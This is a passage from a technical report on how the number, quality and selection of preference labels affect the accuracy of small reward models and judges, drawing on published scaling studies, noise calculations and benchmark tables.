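Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew such curves for chat. Crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful one. The team trained reward models of seven sizes on these choices, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On the helpfulness data, accuracy roughly followed

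$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons.

The formula gives an exchange rate between size and data. If a developer switches to a model ten times smaller, accuracy stays the same when $k$ times as many comparisons make up the loss:

$$0.015\log k = 0.007\log 10, \qquad k = 10^{0.007/0.015} \approx 2.9.$$

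A 4-billion-parameter model would need about 11,700 comparisons to match the accuracy of a 40-billion-parameter model with 4,000. Doubling the number of comparisons improves accuracy as much as making the model 4.4 times larger.

Bai and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, which affects the slope but not the exchange rate. Each doubling of the data adds 1.04 points of accuracy if the logarithm is natural, or 0.45 if it is base 10. The natural logarithm is more likely, since 1.04 is close to the 1.1 points per doubling that *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites from an earlier summarisation project. With natural logarithms, a 4-billion-parameter model reaches about 65% accuracy with 4,000 comparisons and 70% with 80,000.

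The formula doesn't show whether a trained model would beat a frozen judge, because it only compares trained models with one another. A frozen judge has no training comparisons, and at $D = 0$ the logarithm goes to minus infinity, although a good judge may well start at 70% accuracy. The fit also describes only one kind of data. On summaries, the same team found an abrupt change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. Noisy labels probably also flattened the helpfulness curve, since the researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

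To predict when a trained model will overtake a judge, a developer needs the judge's accuracy on the same pairs and the slope of the trained model's accuracy curve. The prediction depends heavily on the slope. The table shows how many labels a model that trails by five points at 4,000 labels would need to catch up, if each doubling kept adding the same number of points.

| Data | Points per doubling | Labels needed |
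|---|---|---|
| Chat helpfulness (Bai and colleagues, natural logarithm) | 1.04 | 112,000 |
| Summaries (cited by Shen and colleagues) | 1.1 | 93,000 |
| Safety preferences (Shen and colleagues) | 2.4 to 4.7 | 17,000 to 8,400 |

Cao and colleagues found a gap of about five points between a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,352 labels and a frozen 27-billion-parameter model. Their small model then gained about 2.4 points each time the number of labels doubled, up to 35,156 labels.

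Shen and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, and the safety figures come from the one where accuracy rose fastest with more data. On all four, the largest models gained least from each doubling of the data. More data helped mainly on test pairs from the same source. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on 10,000 examples from the safety dataset gave higher accuracy there than training on 140,000 from a broader one, so the number of labels is a poor guide to accuracy unless the labels match the task.

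### The threshold at 2,000 comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a curve that is flat at first, whereas the curves above all rise from the start. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs.

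With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss close to that of guessing. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The small samples fell short because they had too few distinct examples, not because they gave too few training steps. Training on the same comparisons four times changed nothing, while training on four times as many fresh comparisons helped substantially.

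If this threshold were general, 1,000 judgements would be nearly useless. But Gao and colleagues warn that part of the result may be an artefact of their setup. Larger models did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones, which contradicted some of the group's other internal findings.

The threshold also seems to have fallen. Two newer studies, described below, got useful reward models from 500 or 600 comparisons, most likely because they started from better models. The proxies used the GPT-3 architecture of 2020, and many had well under a billion parameters. Current small models have trained on far more text, and Maiya and colleagues' label-free probe showed that their activations often separate good answers from bad ones before anyone adds labels. A few hundred comparisons can be enough to pick out a distinction the model already makes, but teaching it a new one takes more.

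The main subject of the 2022 paper was over-optimisation. When a developer selects harder and harder for a high proxy score, the gold score first rises and then falls, because the highest-scoring candidates increasingly owe their scores to the proxy's errors. For best-of-N selection, the gold score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the chosen answers away from the usual ones, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of gain, and $\beta$ is the strength of over-optimisation. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With more training comparisons, gold scores were better and there was less over-optimisation of the proxies.

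For a choice among four plans, $d$ is only 0.80, compared with 2.43 for a choice among 1,000, so the harmful term, $\beta d^2$, is about a ninth as large. A reward model trained on few labels may still choose badly among four plans, but mostly because it is inaccurate, not because selection has pushed it towards strange candidates.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would resist over-optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If it holds, a small model that matches a larger one's loss by training on more labels is no more prone to over-optimisation than the larger one.

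### A law for data

Gao and colleagues found a simple rule for how over-optimisation changes with model size, but not for how it changes with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a rule for the amount of data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with a scalar head. They trained all of the proxies' weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

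For each proxy, the team varied N and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N selection achieved. This peak gain closely followed

$$\text{peak gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each setting. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable. The square root of $M$ explained 80.3% and $M$ itself 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm did predict significantly better than the plain logarithm. Either way, each doubling of the data adds a little less than a constant amount or about the same, and nothing like twice as much.

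If $a$ were zero, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would raise the gain by a factor of $\sqrt{4/3}$, or about 15%. The fitted curves have an intercept, so the true percentage differs from case to case. But the share of the total rise in any interval doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$. Of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, 40% comes from the 9,000 comparisons between 1,000 and 10,000, 35% from the next 90,000, and 15% from those beyond 100,000.

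About three of the ten proxies used in the 99.2% fit had fewer than 2,000 comparisons, so a flat stretch like the one from 2022 would probably have prevented such a close fit.

The square root of a logarithm comes from a simple model of selection in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

1. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses. In this model, the labels carry no information about any others.
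2. Only a fraction $p$ of those responses suit the current prompt, so the selector knows something about roughly $2pM$ candidates.
3. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ when $m$ is large.
4. Selection pressure sets a second limit. For best-of-N selection, the pressure is $K = \log N - (N-1)/N$, the square of the $d$ above.

Together these give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

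For four plans, $K$ is 0.64, so the gain can't exceed 1.13σ. More labels bring the choice closer to that ceiling but don't raise it. The limit from the labels exceeds 1.13σ once $2pM$ reaches about 0.9. The published law describes the peak over values of N up to 8,192, so it doesn't give the learning curve for choosing among four plans.

The experiment's mix of prompts also differs from a developer's. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and one with about 10,000 comparisons covered about 33. Four plans for one repair give only six pairs, so 10,000 plan judgements would cover at least 1,667 repairs. The developer's curve could well be steeper at the start, because each new repair adds information, while the 300th comparison for one prompt probably adds little. The labels also came from a model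 and, in the main experiment, always favoured the response with the higher gold score. When the team made the labels noisy, the formula fitted slightly less well (about 95% to 96%), and for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted marginally better.

### What 4,000 pairs can do

In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers, only to judge answers written from retrieved documents. A good answer has to stick to the documents, and if they don't contain the answer, it should say so. The team had a range of models answer questions from a public search dataset. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then marked which answers were relevant and supported by the documents. In a tenth of the pairs, a crucial document was missing and the better answer was the one that declined to answer.

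The resulting models have 7 to 24 billion parameters, so only the smallest counts as small here. The table shows results in percent on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 test pairs.

| Evaluator | Training pairs | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee 7B, scalar score | 4,000 | 70.0 | 50 |
| RAGferee 24B, scalar score | 4,000 | 75.2 | 50 |
| Skywork 27B, scalar score | 80,000 | 59.7 | 50 |
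| InternLM2 20B, scalar score | 2.4 million | 57.0 | 50 |
| RAGferee 7B, written verdict | 4,000 | 46.8 | 25 |
| RAGferee 14B, written verdict | 4,000 | 53.9 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, prompted | None | 37.3 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | None | 43.4 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | None | 51.9 | 25 |
| OpenAI o1, prompted | None | 55.3 | 25 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat general reward models with up to 27 billion parameters by more than ten points, after training on at most a twentieth as much data. The average accuracy of the four RAGferee models exceeded that of most existing reward models after training on 500 pairs, and that of every earlier evaluator on the benchmark's scores after 1,000. It peaked at 4,000 pairs.

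The comparison with frozen judges is less clear, because the benchmark counts a written verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both presentation orders. Guessing therefore scores 25%, not 50%. OpenAI o1 was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs. Averaging over the two orders would also give it half credit for the pairs it got right only once, putting its accuracy between 55.3% and 77.7%. The 24-billion-parameter model's 75.2% may or may not be better.

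A fairer comparison uses the versions that Coman and colleagues trained to write a verdict, because they were scored on the same two-order test as the frozen judges. Training raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.3% to 53.9%, above DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B and just below o1. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.0% to 46.8%, above Llama 3.1 70B but below DeepSeek-R1 and o1. Training on 4,000 pairs closed most of the accuracy gap between these small models and the best frozen judges of early 2025.

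The improvement was also concentrated in two of the benchmark's eight similarly sized categories, which account for about three quarters of the 24-billion-parameter model's lead over Skywork 27B. On questions the documents can't answer, the model scored 81.6% to Skywork's 23.2%, and on concise answers to questions, 76.5% to 43.5%. It did slightly worse than Skywork on the completeness of summaries. From its training pairs, the model had learned a few rules that general preference data doesn't contain, such as when to prefer a refusal. Plan judging may have similar rules. For example, a reviewer who always rejects plans that discard data, as Plan B does, could probably teach a model that rule with a few hundred examples.

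Two further experiments show how much depends on what the pairs contain. When the team trained without the documents, accuracy fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%, no better than general reward models. For the export repair, this would be like training on plans without the fault report. On RAG-RewardBench, another benchmark for the same kind of task, the RAGferee models scored 59.2% to 63.1%, below the general reward models' 67.3% to 74.1%. Coman and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, since removing its documents barely hurt the general models and improved the RAGferee models. That is plausible, but they didn't check their AI labels against human judgements, so the RAGferee models may have learned some of DeepSeek-V3's tendencies.

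Much smaller models can also do well with more data. In *Tiny Reward Models* (2025), Pan starts from ModernBERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. The prompt shows two answers and ends with a blank for the number of the better one. Pan trains separate 400-million-parameter specialists for chat, reasoning and safety. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

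| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for all three, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM, 70B reward model | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The specialists tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, on average, and beat it on reasoning and safety. But they trained on about 42,000 pairs for safety, 55,000 for reasoning and 183,000 for chat, roughly 10 to 45 times what RAGferee used. They also saw both answers together, which the official test doesn't allow for reward models, and Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. The specialists also beat a single model trained on all the same data by almost 11 points, which is a more useful result. It suggests that a very small model can handle only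 one kind of judgement well, which is a reason to train it only on plans if it will judge only plans.

AgentRM's results at two training sizes are the closest thing to a learning curve for agents. Training on the first 4,000 states gave more than half of the gain from the full set. This is consistent with the early gains in the other studies, although AgentRM's labels were not pairwise judgements.

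### The statistical bound

Statistical theory explains why a few thousand labels can be plenty for one method and far too few for another. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, like a scalar head on a frozen model. Let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that Bradley–Terry training finds from $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

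$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left-hand side looks abstract but has a simple meaning. The matrix $\Sigma$ is built from the feature differences in the training pairs, and the squared error works out as

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\cdot(x_i^{+}-x_i^{-})\big)^2.$$

Each term is the squared error in one pair's score gap, so the bound limits the typical error in the gaps that determine which plan ranks higher. Halving this limit takes four times as many labels, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels cuts it by a factor of 3.2.

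The table gives the square root on the right-hand side, with $\delta$ = 5%, for three of the methods described earlier. The constant $C$ is unknown, so only the ratios between these values are meaningful.

| Trained parameters | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (weights for three criteria) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 41 (probe on layer verdicts) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
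| 2,560 (scalar head) | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

With 1,000 labels, the 41-number probe has a tighter bound than the scalar head has with 10,000, but the bound covers only the error from having too few labels. If three criteria can't express what makes a repair succeed, more labels won't remove the resulting error. Methods with few parameters therefore tend to improve quickly and then level off, while methods with many improve slowly at first but can end up more accurate. Cao and colleagues' results for reweighting and fine-tuning fit this pattern.

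The bound assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in the features, that reviewers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the features and weights have limited size. Most importantly, it assumes that the features stay fixed, which rules out LoRA and full fine-tuning. Putting 4 billion parameters and 4,000 labels into the formula gives a bound of 1,000, which is too loose to be meaningful. Yet fine-tuning on 4,000 pairs worked for Coman and colleagues, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many labels fine-tuning needs.

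The error measure also doesn't reflect features that never differ within a training pair. If no pair differs in whether a plan replaces a library, the weight on that feature has no effect on the measured error and could take almost any value. Plan D differs from the others in this way, so its score could be far too high, and best-of-N selection picks the plan with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues prove that more samples don't always fix this, by constructing cases in which choosing the top-scoring option loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every $n$ above 1. They propose lowering the scores of candidates unlike those in the data. If the data cover the good options well enough, the loss from the final choice then shrinks at the same square-root rate.

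### Preference training before the first label

A model that has already learned from other people's preferences doesn't have to estimate everything from the developer's labels. Imagine a general reward model that gives each plan a score $s_0$, and a developer who keeps it fixed and learns only how to correct it:

$$s = c\,s_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3,$$

where the three features might be whether the plan writes a test, discards data or touches other modules. This has four parameters, and with 1,000 labels the square root in the bound is 0.08, compared with 1.60 for a new scalar head. Fine-tuning a pretrained reward model is less tidy than this, but the reasoning is similar, since training starts near a good solution and the labels need only supply the difference.

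Training reward models on public comparisons first is an older idea than the current models. Bai and colleagues trained all their reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any crowdworkers' choices, so their curve already includes the effect of that earlier training. The proxy reward models in Gao and colleagues' study apparently skipped this stage, which may partly explain the threshold at 2,000.

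In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They then fine-tuned the models on three sets of human preferences, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Training on the Stack Exchange pairs first improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, exceeding 10% on some subtasks.

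Some of what the models learned was surprisingly general. In a smaller test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.3% on RewardBench when trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site, and 84.4% when trained on all of Stack Exchange. This is encouraging for ranking plans, which look little like forum answers.

The benefits for a small verifier are less certain. On tests with a correct answer, such as coding and mathematics, the larger WorldPM models kept improving with more forum data, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Whether a repair will work also has a correct answer, so these tests are the relevant ones for a verifier. Larger models also gained more from the later fine-tuning. On tests of subjective preference, more forum data brought no consistent improvement at any size, partly because some of those tests reward a longer or richer style.

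Careful selection of the data may help small models more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI judges had filtered from 40 million. The 1.7-billion-parameter version outperforms the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average across seven benchmarks. For general preferences, a small model can therefore make up for a 40-fold difference in size if someone else has already produced the labels.

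That advantage mostly disappears on agents' work. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 did slightly worse on Plan-RewardBench than a prompted general model half its size. A reward model like this is probably a better starting point than an ordinary language model, but it doesn't replace labels from agents' own work.

### Estimating the curve for a new task

The slopes in these studies differ by a factor of four or more, so a developer is better off measuring their own curve than using a published one. Training on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pairs and plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the number of pairs gives a rough forecast for 4,000 and 8,000.

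The test set has to be large enough to show how accuracy changes as training judgements are added. At 70% accuracy, 500 independent test pairs give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, or 2.0 points, which could hide a gain of one or two points from doubling the number of judgements. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 1.0 point. Testing every version on the same pairs makes the differences between them more precise. But the six pairs from one repair share the same four plans, so they carry less information than six independent pairs. It is therefore safer to keep whole repairs out of training and test on many of them. The frozen judge belongs on the same plot, with its rubric or weights refitted at each sample size.

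## Who labels, which pairs, and how the model learns from them

A model can learn several times as much from one set of 4,000 judgements as from another, but a learning curve doesn't show this because it counts every judgement equally. How much the model learns depends on how often the labels are wrong, whether the errors follow a pattern, and how informative each pair is.

### The price of wrong labels

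Suppose a labeller picks the worse plan in a share $e$ of pairs, at random. Write the correct label as +1 or −1. The labeller gives that answer with probability $1-e$ and the opposite with probability $e$, so the average answer is $1-2e$ times the correct one. Random flips shrink the signal by this factor but leave the variation between labels about as large as before. Averaging over $n$ labels reduces that variation in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making up for the weaker signal takes about

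$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many labels. At $e = 0.2$ that is 2.8 times, so 4,000 labels with a fifth of them flipped are worth about 1,440 clean ones. The multiplier is 1.2 at 5% and 6.3 at 30%. For Bradley–Terry training it is a lower bound, exact only for pairs with even odds. On a pair where clean labels would favour one plan 90% of the time, flipping a fifth of them raises the number needed 5.9 times.

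A developer rarely knows $e$ but can estimate it by having two people label the same pairs. If they make independent errors at the same rate, they agree with probability $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$. Then $2a - 1 = (1-2e)^2$, so the multiplier is $1/(2a-1)$. In Bai and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 3.8 under these assumptions. If the researchers made no errors, the crowdworkers' error rate was 37% and the multiplier is about 15.

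AI labels can be just as noisy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a leading commercial model judged whether answers agreed with their source documents, and 74.9% of its labels were correct. If its errors were random, four of its labels would be as useful as one clean label.

Asking three people about each pair is usually a poor way to reduce label noise. If each person has an error rate of $e = 0.2$, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, so 1,000 pairs labelled three times are worth 627 clean labels. Using the same 3,000 judgements on 3,000 different pairs is worth 1,080. Repeated labels make more sense when adding a new pair takes much more work than getting another opinion, for example because someone has to run both plans first.

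### Errors that follow a pattern

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that it matters a lot whether the errors are random. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using a grader that accepted or rejected each answer.

One grader accepted 35% of wrong answers by a rule unrelated to their content. The students memorised which wrong answers earned a reward, and after training this grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance, so what they had memorised did not carry over.

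The language-model judges made systematic errors. One judge, on a strict setting, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, a student model trained with that judge refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. Those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions, accounted for most of the effect. With a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those answers by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

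These students answered questions rather than ranking candidates, so the effect may be weaker in a reward model, but it could still occur with plans. If a judge marks down every plan that leaves a field empty, a reward model can detect the empty fields in the plan text and learn to reject Plan A. Human reviewers have habits too, but probably not all the same ones as the large judge that the small model has to beat.

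Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, express the choice between human and AI labels as a formula. Each training step estimates the direction in which to change the model's weights. With $n$ human labels, the expected squared error of that estimate is $V_h/n$. With $N$ AI labels it is

$$B^2 + \frac{V_a}{N},$$

where $V_h$ and $V_a$ measure the variation between individual labels and $B$ is the AI labeller's systematic bias. More AI labels shrink the second term but leave $B^2$ unchanged. Even an unlimited supply therefore beats human labels only while $n < V_h/B^2$. A large AI-labelled set may be better than 200 human judgements and worse than 5,000.

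Frankel and colleagues use both. The AI labeller also labels the human-labelled pairs, which reveals its bias, and the training corrects for that bias with a weight of

$$w = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

Here $S$ is the part of the variation in human labels that the AI labels don't predict. If the AI labeller is unbiased, $w$ is 0 and training relies on its labels. As the bias or the number of human labels grows, $w$ approaches 1.

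In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a separate weight for each training example. Their data are 155,577 human votes from Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and Gemini 3 Flash's labels for the same pairs. An example gets more weight if training on it improves the reward model's results on a small trusted set. With these weights, training on a mixture of human and AI labels worked better than training on either source alone.

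The weights also showed that some of the votes were of little use for a specific purpose. Weighting the human votes cut a small reward model's loss on science, mathematics and coding pairs by 15%, to 0.578. The loss without weights must have been about 0.68, barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair even odds. However, the trusted set for this test had 6,796 pairs, more than many developers would have in total.

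### How a student can beat its teacher

Training a model on a judge's labels teaches it to agree with that judge. With more labels, its rankings get closer to the judge's, including the mistakes, so the result is usually a copy of the judge that takes less compute to run. Human labels can contain information the judge lacks, as Scout's step labels probably did.

A student can still beat its teacher if it has no way to copy the teacher's errors. For example, if a developer shuffles the plans before the judge sees them, a scalar reward model trained on the verdicts has no information about their order. The judge's position bias should then act like random label flips, which more labels can average out. The student would still learn the judge's length bias, because its input includes the full length of each plan.

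Several teachers can also correct one another. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and prompted judges into a system called Weaver. Some of these verifiers are much more accurate than others, so Weaver estimates how far to trust each one from how often they agree. In a simplified version, right and wrong answers are equally common and each verifier is equally accurate on both. If two verifiers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make independent errors, the rate $a_{12}$ at which they agree satisfies

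$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 62% of answers, 1 and 3 on 59%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.36$, so verifier 1 is 80% accurate. The same calculation gives 70% for verifier 2 and 65% for verifier 3, all without any labeled answers. The real system also allows for different error rates on right and wrong answers, and uses correct labels for 1% of the questions to estimate how common right answers are.

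Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method picked a correct answer from 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, MATH500 tests competition mathematics, and MMLU Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | MMLU Pro |
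|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Best single prompted judge | 61.1 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Best single reward model | 58.4 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Weaver | 73.2 | 93.4 | 90.2 |
| 400M student, 80% of the data | 71.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| 400M student, 5% of the data | 42.6 | 78.4 | 69.2 |

The student never beat Weaver, but on GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro it beat each of the much larger models that Weaver combines. It needed a lot of data. For MATH500, 80% of the data is about 40,000 scored answers. With 5%, or about 2,500, the student did no better than taking the first answer. The training and test data also came from the same benchmarks, so the student might do worse on new kinds of questions. The method relies on the verifiers making independent errors. If they make the same errors, as Yue and Vance's judges did, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

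A third way to outperform the teacher is to take labels from real outcomes. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models answer mathematics and logical reading questions 20 times each, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The labels for these roughly 10,000 pairs came from the answer key, so they were reliable even where no judge could have told the answers apart.

Training a 7-billion-parameter judge on these pairs, with rewards for correct verdicts, raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 49.14% to 56.86%. Training the same starting model to imitate judgements written by Llama-3.1-70B instead lowered its accuracy to 42.86%. The two versions differ in training method as well as in labels, so the gap between them is not due to the teacher alone.

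*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares two versions of a judge that can run code. One began by imitating about 10,000 judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the other learned only from rewards on about 26,000 pairs. The rewards-only version did about as well, and was 1.2% better at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the code-running judge reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score at picking the best of several responses.

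However, correct labels don't supply all the knowledge behind them. When Yue and Vance used the answer key as the grader, that knowledge corrected at most about one answer per hundred new questions.

Human preference labels aren't always the best choice. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), training a 70-billion-parameter judge on synthetic data, without human preference labels, raised its RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model on a human-labelled dataset gave 85.6%. For plans, where success is a matter of fact, test results are likely to be better labels than opinions.

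### Near-misses and easy contrasts

As in the worked Bradley–Terry update, a label for Plan A moves the weights in proportion to $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave A. A label for the other plan moves them in proportion to $P$, so the average squared update is

$$P(1-P)^2 + (1-P)P^2 = P(1-P),$$

multiplied by the squared difference between the plans' features. The first factor is largest at even odds. In the earlier example, the reward model scored Plan C at 1.4, Plan A at 1.1 and Plan B at −0.6. $P(1-P)$ is 0.24 for A against C and 0.10 for B against C, so the first label is worth more than twice as much if the feature differences are equal. It is also the label most likely to fix the model's wrong choice of Plan C.

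In active selection, a developer trains the model on a first batch, finds the unlabelled pairs with the highest expected value, sends those to reviewers and trains again. The expected-value calculation must include the feature difference between the two plans. Otherwise the program would keep choosing pairs of near-identical plans, because their odds are even, although the model would learn little from them.

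Near-misses are also harder for reviewers. If a share $e$ of labels is flipped, $P(1-P)$ becomes

$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,[P(1-P)]^2}{Q(1-Q)}, \qquad Q = e + (1-2e)P.$$

A pair with even odds is worth 0.25 with clean labels but only 0.040 if reviewers mislabel 30% of such pairs. An easy pair, with $P$ at 95% and 2% of labels flipped, is worth 0.033, almost as much. Near-misses are therefore most valuable when the label comes from something other than opinion, such as a test result or a flaw the developer inserted, as in some of Plan-RewardBench's pairs.

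In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of choosing training pairs. They started with 10,000 pairs from Skywork-Preference, a carefully checked dataset, and kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. After they removed near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, 707 remained. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench after training on different selections.

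| Training pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8 |
| 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena | 68.3 |
| 1,000 random pairs from Skywork-Preference | 75.4 |
| 1,000 longest pairs from Skywork-Preference | 74.2 |
| 1,000 Skywork-Preference pairs that the model got wrong | 76.1 |
| 707 pairs filtered for difficulty, variety and correctness | 76.5 |

Switching from a noisy source to a carefully checked one added 7.1 points. Choosing difficult pairs within the better source added only 0.7, so a developer with limited time should probably check the labels before building a system to choose pairs.

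Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create extra pairs without writing new text. They start with 1,000 labelled pairs and represent each answer as a vector of final activations from a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. A small network learns to compress each vector to 16 numbers and rebuild it. Adding a little noise to the 16 numbers before rebuilding gives a slightly different vector. They treat each variant of a preferred answer as better than the variants of rejected ones, and train another small network to score the vectors.

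They tested the result by choosing the best of 16 chat answers, and a separate reward model graded the choices. Expanding the data eightfold with synthetic vectors raised the average grade from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating new answers as text, labelling them with a reward model and fine-tuning the whole model raised it from 1.49 to 1.93. The synthetic vectors were also 18 times faster to produce. But the grades measure agreement with another reward model, which may differ from human opinion.

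Tao and colleagues prove that the score gap in a synthetic pair is at least the original gap minus an allowance for the noise and the rebuilding error. For a near-miss, that allowance can exceed the gap, so the synthetic pair may have the wrong label. Pairs also helped less when they were too easy because the researchers had forced the preferred and rejected answers far apart in the compressed space. Noisy copies can help a model make better use of 1,000 judgements, but they can't add a fact missing from all those judgements.

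### A score or a reasoned verdict

The same labels can train a model to output a score or to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues compare the two. Their method, Think-J, first trains the judge to imitate short explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the 707 selected pairs. The main version then uses reinforcement learning, as with Scout, but rewards correct verdicts, so the labels don't need to include reasons.

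The scalar models in the table use the Bradley–Terry loss with the same starting models and preference data. The figures are percent accuracy on RewardBench for two public sets of human preferences.

| Model and training data | Untrained, prompted | Scalar score | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 68.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 68.8 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 85.3 |
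| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 77.4 | 79.0 | 82.0 |

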